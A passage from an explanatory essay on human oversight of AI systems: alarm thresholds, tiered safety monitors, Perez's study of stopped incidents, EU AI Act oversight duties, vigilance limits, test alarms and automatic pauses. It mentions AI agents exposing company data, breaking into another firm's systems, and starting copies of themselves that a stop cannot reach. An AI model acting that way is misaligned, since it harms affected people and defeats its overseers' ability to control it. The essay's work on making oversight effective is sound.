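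Fewer alarms are only an indirect sign of improvement, because a hospital could reach zero by switching them all off. To find out whether a reduction has helped, the hospital would have to measure how quickly staff respond to the remaining alarms and whether they miss fewer emergencies. An operator of an AI system can first test a new threshold on stored data to check that it would still have caught the recorded faults.

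### Who can stop an AI system

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are introducing agents faster than they can build ways to monitor them. They report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In March 2026, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

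They recommend matching the monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets far more attention than one that summarises meetings. Light checks can also come before full ones. By its own figures, Anthropic reduced the computation for one of its safety filters from 23% of what the model itself used to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full one only on what looked suspicious. The same arrangement could save a human reviewer's time, but the reviewer would never see the cases that pass the light check, so the operator should still send the reviewer a few of those at random.

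*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reported incidents under rules Perez fixed beforehand. Perez kept 1,213 of the incidents, and about 80% of those involved no stop. When a stop would have been possible, cases of false information and economic harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while cases of physical harm and cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

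Such a collection, like accident reports, leaves out many systems that somebody stopped in time, so the 80% is probably too high for faults in general. Perez's study is better evidence that employees can lack either the authority or the means to stop an agent. A company may have a working stop control that no employee feels entitled to use, or it may have an employee in charge of stopping an agent that has already started copies of itself elsewhere.

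Sometimes the victim is the first party able to act. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An operator therefore needs a contact point that outsiders can find and that somebody monitors. The experience of FirstEnergy's neighbours in 2003 showed the same need.

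Giving everyone the authority to stop something isn't enough either. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston on 27 February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. Pressing the button required no training or permission, but it was nobody's job to press it.

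### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duties on these points, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, including education, the courts and decisions about hiring or dismissing workers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that only orders stock for a shop would probably not be high-risk, while one that also recommends dismissing staff probably would.

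Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

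The article also calls for overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output. Awareness alone may not help much, judging by Mackworth's warning about the danger zone.

Article 72 is closer to a duty to look for drift. It requires the provider to plan how to monitor the system after sale, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no limit on false alarms or detection delay, so two providers could both comply with monitors of very different quality. Customers will also hold much of the data, and the provider has to arrange to get it.

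These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In June 2026, EU governments approved amendments that moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should apply from the same dates.

A system already on the market by then generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have a later deadline for the systems they use. A hiring program that a company installs in 2027 and never redesigns could therefore drift for years without the duty to monitor it ever applying.

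Outside Europe, there are fewer binding requirements about stopping AI systems. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found such requirements in only seven.

### A stop that is needed once in three years

*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) raises a serious objection to relying on a human overseer at all. It argues that watching an automatic system for rare failures is perhaps the task human attention is least suited to. The more reliable the AI becomes, the less its overseer has to do, and the less ready they are when it fails. In a team, each member may also assume that a colleague or the AI itself will notice a failure. A law that requires an overseer could then mainly serve to give people someone to blame when the system fails.

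The argument is strongest for people who watch a screen or approve an agent's actions one after another. It applies less to someone who does other work and gets a call when an alarm goes off, because that person isn't keeping watch. But a person on call still has to deal with false alarms, and may have forgotten how to stop the system when they need to. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory findings don't always carry over to real jobs, and that there is very little research on teams that work alongside AI monitors.

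**Test alarms** make signals less rare. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards tell the screener whether the weapon was a test. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, studied the same idea in four experiments on sonar operators, who search for weak signals and usually never learn how they did. The disc experiment suggests that test alarms would help, since people find more signals when signals are common. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that people who train with frequent signals still do better once signals become rare.

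Suppose the operator of the system with four alarms a year adds one realistic test a month. A proper investigation would then find something in about 12 of the 16 alarms each year, compared with one in 11 before. The tests also measure how well staff respond, though one good year is not strong evidence. If staff answer all 12 tests correctly, the operator can be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 22% of such alarms.

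Test alarms can lead staff to treat a real alarm as another test. To prevent this, the operator can require the full response to every alarm and reveal only at the end whether it was a test. Tests that require only a click would teach staff to respond by reflex, like train drivers who press the button of a vigilance device without thinking.

Drills check whether staff can actually stop the system, which a test alarm on a screen does not. A drill that ended only when a real job had stopped might have exposed the confusion over who should act, which delayed OpenAI's staff in September 2026. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual person is on holiday, because an announced drill at ten in the morning shows that people know the procedure, but not that they would notice the alarm.

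**Automatic action** removes the need for a quick human response, because the monitor pauses the system and a person then decides whether to restart it. In the rare-event example, this would cause about 11 stops for each real case of drift, so it is worthwhile only if catching the drift early prevents more than about 11 times the harm caused by a stop. An invoice agent can easily meet that condition, because an hour's pause costs little and a day of payments to the wrong accounts may cost a great deal. A hospital algorithm that prompts urgent treatment may not meet it, so the operator could instead let the system continue and have a doctor check its output until the cause of the alarm is clear.

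People are better suited to deciding whether to restart a system than to waiting for a fault, because the decision is active work with the evidence in front of them. But they may be under pressure to restart quickly, and after ten false stops, the next one will look false too. None of the 40 documents in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. An operator can write its own rule in advance, for example that the invoice agent stays off until a named person has checked its last 20 payments by hand.
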